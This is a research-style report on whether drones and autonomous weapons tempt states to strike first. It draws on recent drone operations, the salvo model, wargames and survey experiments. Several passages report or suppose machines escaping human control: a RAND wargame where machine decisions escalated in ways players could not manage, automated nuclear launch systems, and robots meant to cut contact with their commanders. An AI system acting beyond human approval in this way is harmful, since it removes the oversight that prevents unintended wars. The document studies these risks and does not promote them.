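If its drones are in ten depots, the state does better to strike first once it thinks an attack is more than 33 percent likely. That threshold rises to 91 percent if the drones are in vans. The real effect of losing drones is unlikely to be this regular. If 100 drones are enough for the mission, losing most of the force may matter little, but if the state needs hundreds at once to overwhelm the enemy's defences, losing half may make the rest useless.

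Dispersed drones are harder to guard, maintain and bring together for a large attack. Moving drones out of their depots during a crisis could also look like preparation for war, just as submarines leaving port can. A state avoids the second problem if it disperses its drones in peacetime.

### Cheap drones against expensive forces

Hard-to-find drones can still threaten aircraft, radars and ships that are easy to find. Expensive equipment is often difficult to disperse because it depends on a few special facilities, whereas a small drone needs only a van. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, notes that Russia has about a hundred military airfields, but only about a quarter have the 3,000-metre runway that its heaviest bombers need, and only four were suitable as permanent bases for them.

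A state with both aircraft and drones may therefore feel pressure to use its aircraft before they are lost, even if its drones are safe. Its drones may also create the same pressure for a rival that keeps its aircraft in the open.

Iran's attacks on US bases in 2026 show how exposed such forces can be. Military Times' *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026) counted at least seven bases in five countries where Iran had struck radars, communications equipment or aircraft. At Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, Iranian attacks damaged five refuelling aircraft in mid-March and an E-3 radar plane on 27 March. The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack on Prince Sultan Air Base Reportedly Struck U.S. KC-135s* (2026) reported that earlier satellite photos showed several tankers parked close together in the open. Drones did not cause all of this damage. The 27 March attack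 also involved a missile, according to AP's *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base* (2026).

Geography can make drones more useful to the defender than to the attacker. Hanacek and Richards argue in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that Taiwan should buy large numbers of drones to resist a Chinese invasion. Carrying a 10-pound payload across the Taiwan Strait would generally take a fuel-burning drone weighing several hundred pounds, which would have to find hidden targets. A light battery-powered drone hidden on Taiwan could carry the same payload against ships in the open. If they are right, China would find it hard to destroy Taiwan's drones first. Taiwan would also gain little by using short-range drones early, because they could not reach the fleet until it approached.

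### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes 18 months of planning and, by Ukraine's account, 117 drones. Trucks carried them close to the bases in wooden containers with remote-controlled roofs. Pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks, probably from Ukraine. The security service said that some drones lost their signal and switched to AI to follow a planned route. The attack still relied heavily on human direction, as The Cipher Brief noted, so it was not a swarm in the sense that worries Altmann and Sauer.

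Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, according to the official statement reproduced in TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*. Independent counts were much lower. Janes compared video with satellite images and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. US officials thought the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* put the number destroyed at 15.

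The 12 aircraft in the Janes count included seven Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. Starchak cites estimates that Russia had 60 to 73 heavy bombers at the start of the year, so it lost roughly a tenth of them in one day. It was building only about one a year. But bombers made up only 12 to 13 percent of Russia's nuclear delivery systems, so the seven were a little over 1 percent of the total.

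The bombers were close together in the open. Russia's military leaders had talked about building shelters since 2022 but had not built any. Starchak thinks this was partly because they assumed nobody would attack nuclear bombers for fear of a nuclear response.

That response did not come. Russia's defence ministry said its forces had repelled some of the attacks and admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. Starchak concludes that attacks like this in a local conventional war will not provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the worst version of Johnson's argument. But Russia used these bombers mainly to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, and the attacks did not damage its other nuclear forces. A state that lost half of its missile submarines might react very differently.

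The attack shows that a surprise drone strike can destroy a meaningful share of an exposed force without long-range missiles. But Ukraine had already been in a full-scale war with Russia for more than three years, so it was not deciding whether to go to war, and it had already suffered most of the harms that would make a government hesitate to start one. The attack is therefore poor evidence about whether the ability to destroy parked aircraft with drones would tempt a government to start a war.

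Starchak also asks how a victim could identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. A government that expected to stay anonymous would expect less retaliation, which would lower *a*.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Less than two weeks later, Israel used hidden drones to open a war. At 3 a.m. on 13 June 2025, about 70 commandos inside Iran fired drones and missiles at air-defence batteries and ballistic missile launchers, according to ProPublica. *In suitcases and trucks*, a Ynetnews summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Israel had smuggled in hundreds of drones, with parts carried in suitcases, trucks and tankers, and that Israeli teams destroyed dozens of missiles before Iran could launch them.

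The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) judged that the strikes probably hampered Iran's immediate retaliation with ballistic missiles. Iran still launched more than 100 drones at Israel about six hours later. Israeli officials told ProPublica that the commando raids were pivotal and let the air force bomb Iran repeatedly without losing a plane. The officials had an interest in making the operation look impressive, and the commandos used missiles as well as drones, so it is hard to know how much the drones contributed.

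This is stronger evidence of a first-strike advantage than the Ukrainian attack. By destroying launchers and air defences first, Israel reduced the damage it could expect from a war it started, which means a smaller *a*. Israel's motive was preventive, since it wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The drones made acting on that motive less dangerous, but the advantage they gave doesn't explain why Israel went to war.

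Drones hidden in an enemy's country also create pressure to use them before they are found, since one discovery could lead investigators to the rest. Ukraine's planned strike on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way there. A similar accident weeks earlier might have exposed the whole operation. Police and border guards are more alert in a crisis, so a government with drones already in place would have good reason to use them quickly.

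### The 2026 war with Iran

In the war that began in February 2026, Iran's dispersed drone force faced a much heavier first strike. About 200 Israeli jets struck some 500 missile and air-defence targets on the first day, according to the Alma Center's *Daily Report* (2026), and US forces attacked as well. OPB's *What to know about the new US-Israel attacks on Iran* (2026) noted that within about 12 hours the US military was reporting "hundreds of Iranian missile and drone attacks".

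Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before a ceasefire on 7 April, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Iran spread out its launches and hid drones in tunnels and among civilian and industrial buildings. Launches fell sharply after the first few weeks, but Iran and its allies still launched around 137 drones on the day of the ceasefire.

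Estimates of what Iran lost vary widely. Near the end of March, the US military thought it had damaged or destroyed about half of the stockpiles, launch equipment and trained crews behind the drone campaign. After the ceasefire, US estimates for the arsenal and its factories rose as high as 85 percent. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that US intelligence had put surviving drone capability at about 50 percent after five weeks of bombing. The Pentagon's spokesman called their report "completely wrong".

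Some of the disagreement is about what counts as lost. The same US assessment found about half of Iran's missile launchers intact, while Israeli officials put the share at 20 to 25 percent, leaving out launchers that were buried or trapped in tunnels. Many of the buried launchers may have been out of action only temporarily, since by early May Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, including 30 of 33 along the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Even the high estimates of losses were made after weeks of bombing, so the first strike alone probably destroyed a much smaller share.

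Israel called its attack preemptive, as TWZ's *U.S. And Israel At War With Iran* (2026) reported. It would have been preemptive only if Israel believed Iran was about to attack. The Trump administration said it was concerned that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which again suggests the attack was preventive.

Iran's own behaviour is better evidence about use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Iran and its allies made 85 to 90 percent of their pre-ceasefire drone launches in the first two or three weeks, which could mean that Iran wanted to use its drones before the bombing destroyed them. It could equally mean that Iran wanted to overwhelm its enemies' defences, or that the bombing later made launches harder. But Iran did not strike before the war began, even though Israel and the United States had attacked it eight months earlier and it had good reason to fear another attack. It had less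 to lose by waiting because it had hidden drones and missiles. It also had little to gain from starting a war against two much stronger air forces. A single case cannot show which reason mattered more.

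## Does fighting at machine speed reward the side that fires first?

Hiding drones, as Iran did, helps only if their owner still has time to use them after the enemy attacks. There might not be enough time at machine speed, when the two sides act and react faster than people can follow and approve each step.

Horowitz raised this worry in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to GovAI's summary of his work, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how autonomous weapons may operate faster and may leave people with less control over battlefield choices. Governments that hope to win quickly have a reason to attack early, and so do governments that fear being beaten before they can respond. Both also have a reason to delegate authority to machines or local commanders in advance, since asking for approval takes time.

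In the strike-threshold rule, *a* is the loss from a war the government starts, and *b* is the loss from a war the enemy starts. The hope of a quick win lowers *a*, and the fear of a quick defeat raises *b*. If *a* falls from the baseline of 40 to 30 and *b* rises from 100 to 120, the threshold drops from 40 to 25 percent. Delegation adds a different danger, because a machine that can act without approval may start a war that its government would have decided against. An enemy that knows this has more reason to expect an attack.

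### How much time does a faster decision save?

The time an attack takes is the decision time plus the flight time, and AI mainly shortens the decision. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 33 minutes to cover 100 km but only 20 seconds to cover 1 km. The table uses assumed approval times of one minute for a person and one second for software.

| Distance | Flight time | Total with human approval | Total with software | Time saved |
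|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 2,000 seconds | 2,060 seconds | 2,001 seconds | 3 percent |
| 10 km | 200 seconds | 260 seconds | 201 seconds | 23 percent |
| 1 km | 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 21 seconds | 74 percent |

Faster decisions matter most at close range, such as when two swarms patrol near each other. Leys notes that a human supervisor may then become a liability. A victim that detects drones taking off 100 km away has half an hour to think. But a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers that distance in 100 seconds, so waiting a minute for approval uses up more than half the warning time.

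Software can save far more time in planning, where staff may spend hours matching targets to weapons. But a state preparing a surprise attack chooses when to begin and can do that work beforehand, so the time saved matters more once a war is under way.

The war in Ukraine also gives reason to doubt that fighting at machine speed brings a quick victory. *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* (Kasapoğlu, 2026) describes a battle fought at that speed, yet after more than four years of war, an army's ability to manoeuvre still depended on wearing down the enemy's sensors, supplies and command networks. Ukraine and Russia have had years to adapt to each other, though, so an opening attack on an unprepared country might go faster.

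### Speed or firepower?

A simple model of naval combat helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of firepower. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed it for ships that fire missiles in salvos. In the version that Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, sets out, one salvo has this effect:

Units lost = (attacking units × shots per unit − defending units × intercepts per unit) / hits needed to put one unit out of action

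Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of units present. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains that jamming and decoys also count as defensive power, so an intercept does not have to be a shot.

Suppose two forces each have 10 units, every unit fires 2 shots, and one hit destroys a unit. The result depends on how many incoming shots each unit can intercept.

| Intercepts per unit | Destroyed by the first salvo | Destroyed by the survivors' reply | Each side's losses if both fire at once |
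|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1 intercept per unit, 10 of the 20 shots get through, and whoever fires first destroys the other side without losing anything. With 1.5 intercepts per unit, the first salvo destroys 5 units. The 5 survivors fire 10 shots back, but the attacker can intercept 15, so none get through. If the attacker can reload, a second salvo destroys the survivors. With 2 intercepts per unit, the defence stops every shot and firing first gains nothing.

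The formula does not include time, so making both sides decide ten times faster would change nothing in the table. Doubling the shots per unit to 4, however, would let the first salvo destroy everything even if each unit could intercept 3. The advantage of firing first comes from having more firepower than the other side's defences can handle, and it shrinks when units are tougher. If each unit could intercept 1 shot and took 3 hits to put out of action, the first salvo would disable about 3 units and the reply about 1.

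Speed determines which side can use this advantage and whether the victim can launch its own salvo before the first one lands. Suppose each side loses the equivalent of 10 units in a war, whoever starts it, and waiting causes no loss unless the enemy attacks. With 1 intercept per unit, a side that strikes first loses 10 in all and a side that is struck first loses 20, so striking first reduces expected losses if the chance of an enemy attack is above a threshold of 50 percent. If both sides can launch before the enemy's salvo arrives, each loses 20 whoever starts, and the threshold rises to 100 percent. Fast reactions on both sides would therefore remove the reward for firing first.

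If one side can react that fast and the other cannot, only the faster side has a reason to attack. It loses 10 if it strikes first, because its slower enemy cannot reply in time, and 20 if the enemy strikes first. The slower side loses 20 whether it strikes first or is struck first.

Altmann and Sauer fear that fast replies could cause an accidental clash. Two forces 1 km apart would have only 20 seconds to detect an attack and launch, so a false alarm could lead both to fire even if neither had a reason to attack deliberately.

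Pacific carrier battles offer some support for the salvo model. Hughes found that in 1942 one carrier's aircraft could put roughly one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers faced two, the three could put both out of action by attacking first and lose none of their own. If the two attacked first, they would leave the larger fleet with one carrier. In the four big carrier battles of 1942, 13 of the 23 carriers engaged were put out of action. By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes had to add defences to the model to match the results.

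Striking first at sea depended mostly on finding the enemy first. The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) cites Midway as the obvious case of an inferior force winning this way. A quick decision doesn't help a commander who doesn't know where the enemy is, which is one reason hidden drone launchers are less exposed than the table implies.

Hughes did not think the model could predict battles. It assumes that defences stop every accurate shot until they are saturated, and it depends on numbers that nobody knows beforehand, such as how many shots will hit. A government in a crisis may not know whether each of its units can intercept one shot or two, and in the example that difference decides whether it loses everything or nothing.

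### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that explored how machine speed might affect a crisis. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, asked in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) whether things can escalate at machine speeds if countries make decisions at machine speeds.

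Junichi Fukuda described the moves for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack to cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

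China then followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

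Those were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines as a deliberate act that crosses an adversary's red line without the attacker knowing it. Wong likewise said that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. But it is hard to find a move in Fukuda's account where a slower machine would have changed the outcome. He emphasises two other causes: the Americans could not understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions,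 and attacking machines seemed less serious than attacking people. The second cause supports Leys's point that losing machines provokes less anger, and his warning that governments may take more risks with them.

RAND inferred that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, but this left it reacting to China's moves. A government might therefore let machines make more of the decisions to avoid losing the initiative, even if it understands the risk.

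Players also used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, explains how this could help prevent a war. If a state sets an uncrewed blockade to fire on any ship that comes too close, an approaching enemy can no longer hope that the defenders will lose their nerve. Sacks thinks this is most stable when the machines behave predictably and the enemy knows this. RAND, however, concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

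RAND called its report exploratory, and one game cannot show what machine speed does in general. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine, and without a matching game played at human speed, nobody can tell how much the automation mattered. CSIS ran its early 2023 crisis games, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*, as a randomised trial that varied how much experienced players knew about a rival's AI, which makes causes easier to separate. Games with AI players have not settled the question either. League and Dawson (2026) answered "We Don't Know" to the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after having AI players act as two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute.

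RAND's game is also weak evidence about the reward for firing first, because China fired its missiles at the fleets in retaliation for the submarine. The game mostly shows how a conflict can grow once it has begun.

### From fast conventional war to nuclear launch

The fear of losing quickly could also affect how governments plan to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes a government that expects AI to make conventional war very fast. It worries that it could lose before its leaders have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or that an attack could kill them. It might then plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which Johnson also fears. Or it might give commanders permission in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital, which is called pre-delegation.

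Both policies make retaliation more certain and so reduce the enemy's gain from striking first, but they make a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. Time pressure makes such judgements harder, because people in a hurry rely more on intuition than on deliberate reasoning. They may also defer to a machine they trust too much.

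Horowitz gives several reasons why this may not happen. Nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. Leaders also dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner, say in one minute instead of five, could also give them more time to think. But it would have to be reliable, and engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. The argument is also weaker where the same command systems serve nuclear and conventional forces, since a conventional attack could put the nuclear forces at risk.

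Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike forces will automate less, because a faster but less reliable system is worth the risk mainly to a state that doubts it could retaliate. He had already made this argument with Scharre and Velez-Green in 2019. His example of a confident state is the United States, which declared in 2022 that a human would remain "in the loop" for actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers may result from its conventional weakness.

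These cases fit the claim but don't prove it. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz himself suggests that autocrats may want automation because they distrust their soldiers. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, yet it too has said it will not integrate AI into key decisions about using them.

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it developed Perimeter, a partly automated system that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Historians disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. If those accounts are right, a large arsenal is not enough to make a government feel secure unless it also believes that somebody will survive to give the order to retaliate.

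Horowitz suggests that countries could agree to keep people in control of nuclear launches. But he expects the countries least sure of their second-strike forces to be less willing to sign, particularly if they fear losing their leaders to an attack at machine speed.

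## Do endurance and expendability make it easier to wait?

A government can wait out a crisis only if its forces have enough endurance, meaning that they can stay ready to fight for that long. Waiting is also easier if the forces are expendable, meaning that the government loses little when the enemy destroys some of them. A force can have one of these qualities without the other. A small battery-powered drone is expendable but has to land within the hour, while the American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft can fly for more than a day but can cost over $100 million.

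### How long can a force stay ready?

The table compares four uncrewed systems using approximate published figures. The last column does not account for travel time to and from the patrol area.

| System | Time it can stay out | Launches needed to keep one on patrol for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mavic 3, a small battery-powered quadcopter | 40 minutes | 1,080 |
| Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft | 30 hours | 24 |
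| Magura V5, a Ukrainian attack boat | 60 hours | 12 |
| Saildrone Explorer, a wind-powered surveillance vessel | Up to 12 months | 1 |

But a quadcopter can sit in a box for months and still take off within minutes if somebody keeps its batteries charged. Its short flight time makes waiting harder only when it has to be in the air to be useful, for example to watch a border. Some weapons can also wait in position. Leys gives the example of the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that stays underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship.

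In the strike-threshold rule, the cost of staying ready is part of *w*, the loss from waiting if no attack comes. In the baseline case, the government loses 40 in a war it starts and 100 in a war the enemy starts. If keeping its forces on alert costs 1 a day and it expects the crisis to last another 20 days, *w* is 20 and the threshold falls from 40 to 25 percent. With forces that cost a tenth as much to keep ready, *w* is 2 and the threshold is 39 percent. The government could avoid the cost by standing its forces down, but an enemy attack would then do more damage. If that raised *b*, the loss when the enemy starts the war, from 100 to 160, the threshold would again be 25 percent.

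In 1967 Israel's army relied on reservists, and calling them up in May took so many people away from their jobs that the government could not keep the army mobilised for long. Egypt had a larger standing army and could leave its troops in Sinai for longer. Israel therefore had a reason to attack soon even if it did not fear an Egyptian attack. Machines that could take the place of some reservists would have eased this pressure, although they too need people to maintain and guard them.

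The Israeli case also suggests that endurance helps most when both sides have it. If one side can stay on alert for months and the other only for weeks, the second has the stronger reason to strike, and its rival might prolong the crisis on purpose.

### What cheap losses change

A navy that loses a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard will be under great pressure to respond before it knows what sank the ship. If it loses an uncrewed boat instead, it can send another to look for the wreckage, and the government has time to find out whether the incident was an attack, an accident or a malfunction. Expendability also lowers *b*, the loss from a war the enemy starts, as long as the machines are not protecting something vital.

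The opposing argument is that expendable forces also make it easier to start a fight. If machines replace soldiers in attack as well as defence, a state loses less in a war whichever side starts it, which lowers the strike threshold whenever the state would also lose something by waiting. Halving the losses from war has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the losses from waiting.

Endurance can cancel this effect if it makes waiting cheaper too:

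| Case | *a* | *b* | *w* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.33 |
| War costs half as much | 20 | 50 | 10 | 0.25 |
| War and waiting both cost half as much | 20 | 50 | 5 | 0.33 |
| War costs half as much and waiting costs nothing | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0.40 |

But endurance can reduce only the part of *w* that comes from keeping forces ready. If waiting means the government will have to give up territory, a drone that can patrol for a year does little to reduce *w*.

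One side's expendable forces can also make it harder for the other to wait. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, argues that repeated attacks by cheap drones use up the defender's much more expensive interceptors. When the defender uses them faster than industry can replace them, it has to choose between accepting more risk and escalating. For example, a hypothetical defender with 1,000 interceptors that fires 50 a night and receives 10 new ones a day will run out in 25 days. It may prefer to attack the launch sites while it still has some left. Dar is writing about long conventional wars, so the argument applies more to escalation during a war than to the first strike. A state could face similar pressure before a war if its rival kept sending drones to test its defences.

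### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

The best experimental evidence on expendability comes from wargames in which the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compared how military personnel responded to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) begins with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. These incidents may have differed in other ways, so the wargames varied only the aircraft.

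Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell supporting Dakastan, a fictional ally in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

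None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" The crewed-aircraft teams were more willing to take risks, and two planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

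Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be pure luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. The transcripts help explain the difference. The drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, but most thought a strike would be too escalatory, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

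In the games, the loss of the crewed aircraft also involved four deaths, so the games alone cannot separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of losing them. A survey of 158 US military officers helps separate the two by varying whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

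The games provide less evidence about what happens next. Katunia's moves were scripted, so it could not respond to a strike or exploit American restraint. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation, so restraint after losing a drone may lead to more losses. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses once they seriously weaken a state's forces, which would happen sooner to a state with few drones.

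The drone in the games was unarmed and remotely piloted. A state might react more strongly to losing an armed swarm that protects its fleet, since the loss would leave the fleet exposed. Lin-Greenberg acknowledged in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) that the effect of greater autonomy is unknown. The teams also chose how to respond to an attack, not whether to strike first. The games are therefore good evidence that losing machines rather than people makes it easier to hold back after an incident, but only indirect evidence about preemption.

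### Iran's shootdown of a US drone in 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran the year before, and tension was high. President Trump approved strikes in response but called them off shortly before they were due to begin. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a broader war. Trump gave this view some support when he said, as quoted by Lin-Greenberg, "We had nobody in the drone", and added that a crew would have made a big difference. The drone cost about $130 million, so it was not expendable in the ordinary sense of being cheap, but Trump could treat its loss as tolerable because nobody had died.

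But the lack of a crew did not stop Trump from approving the strikes. He said he cancelled them after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to shooting down a drone. The expected Iranian deaths therefore mattered too, and a plan to hit an empty radar site might have gone ahead.

Several other things could explain the restraint. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace, which made it harder to present a strike as self-defence. Trump suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake. He had also campaigned against long wars in the Middle East, and Iran could have retaliated against American bases or oil shipping. The cyberattack also let him respond without killing anyone.

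Trump's later decisions fit the idea that deaths mattered more than whether a machine or a crewed base was hit. In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed it, and days later killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. In response, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles injured many but killed no one, and Trump did not strike back. One president made these decisions within about seven months, so they are weak evidence of how other leaders would act.

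Removing the crew may make restraint easier, but crewed losses do not always lead to retaliation either. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, and the United States sent a large naval force but did not strike. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, and Kennedy held back. He had strong reasons to avoid a wider war because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in Cuba.

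### Fewer escalations or more fights?

Like Leys, Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make confrontations more common but each one less dangerous (*The Remote Revolution*, 2025). He describes a "moral hazard" in which leaders take more risks because their own people are not in danger (quoted in Schleusener).

Whether drones make war more or less likely depends on how much they reduce the risk per incident and how many more incidents they cause. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose crewed patrols lead to 10 incidents in a decade, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is about 40 percent. If drones reduce the risk per incident to 1 percent but raise the number of incidents to 40, the chance falls to about 33 percent. With 60 incidents, it rises to about 45 percent. In this example, drones make war less likely only if they multiply the number of incidents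 by less than about five.

NATO's experience with Russian aircraft suggests that states treat drones differently than fighter jets. According to MIT News, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones in 2025, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. However, attack drones may carry explosives and crash into houses, so governments have safety reasons to shoot at them that do not apply in the same way to jets.

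States do not always shoot, even at drones. Romania began shooting down stray drones from the war in Ukraine only in July 2026, after years of incursions (ABC News, *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions*, 2026). In September, Italian jets on a NATO mission shot down a drone over Lithuania (ABC News, *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace*, 2026). If such shootdowns become routine, each may attract less attention, but there will also be more chances to hit the wrong aircraft.

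The Remote Revolution also argues that a drone attack offends the victim's honour less than other attacks and so provokes less retaliation. This probably depends on what the drone hits and whether it kills anyone. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

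RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) bears more directly on who starts wars. The dissertation, submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It argues that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits. The author considers none of these effects guaranteed but thinks each would slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force.

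The author also tested whether robotic weapons would increase Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, and found no significant effect. Moral arguments had the most influence. The lack of effect is evidence against the idea that sparing soldiers makes the public more supportive of war, at least in Russia. Lin-Greenberg cites earlier research in which Americans were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft, so the effect may differ between countries. Russians may also be reluctant to tell a researcher what they think about a war. A leader who doesn't depend on public support might still find robotic weapons attractive for other reasons.

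The dissertation recommends that the United States concentrate on improving its prospects in a war and lowering the cost of mobilising, rather than on making the fighting itself cheaper. Cheaper mobilisation reduces what this report calls the cost of readiness. A defender that can afford to send forces early and keep them in place makes more believable promises to help and has less reason to end a crisis by striking. Cheaper fighting would also help the defender, but if competitors copied the technology, it would lower the cost of attacking too.

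### Can machines show resolve?

Sending a machine may do little to convince an enemy that its owner will fight, because losing it matters so little. Schelling argued that a small American force in an allied country could deter an invasion it could not stop, because an attack would kill Americans and make it very hard for their government to stay out. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Leys imagines Congress replacing the American soldiers near South Korea's border with North Korea with robotic sentries. The sentries might shoot just as well, but North Korea could destroy them without killing any Americans. South Korea might then trust the United States less and build up its own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

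In the rule, the sentries would lower *b* for the United States, which would have less to lose from a North Korean attack and so less reason to preempt one. But they could raise *p*, the chance that North Korea attacks. Expendable forces may thus weaken a state's incentive to strike first in a crisis but make a deliberate attack on its ally more tempting.

Leys suggests using robots to support the soldiers so that the tripwire stays in place. The alternative is to program the robots to strike North Korea automatically if enough of its troops cross the border. Washington would also have to program them to cut contact with their commanders once a strike was triggered, so that South Korea would trust Washington not to call off the attack. A glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war that neither side wanted.

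The evidence on whether uncrewed systems weaken deterrence is thin. RAND concluded from its 2020 wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings could hold if an ally cares mainly about having capable forces on its territory, while an enemy cares about whether attacking those forces would kill Americans. A single exploratory game cannot confirm this explanation.

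Cheap forces may also make threats more credible, because a threat to fight is easier to believe if the state making it would lose little by carrying it out. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that a much stronger state can use autonomous weapons to signal credibly without expensive signals such as tripwires, and that the weapons widen the existing gap in power. The expected effects are different between states of roughly equal strength. That makes sense because an equal can retaliate against cities and crewed bases, so fighting it would bring serious losses even if the first battles destroyed only machines.

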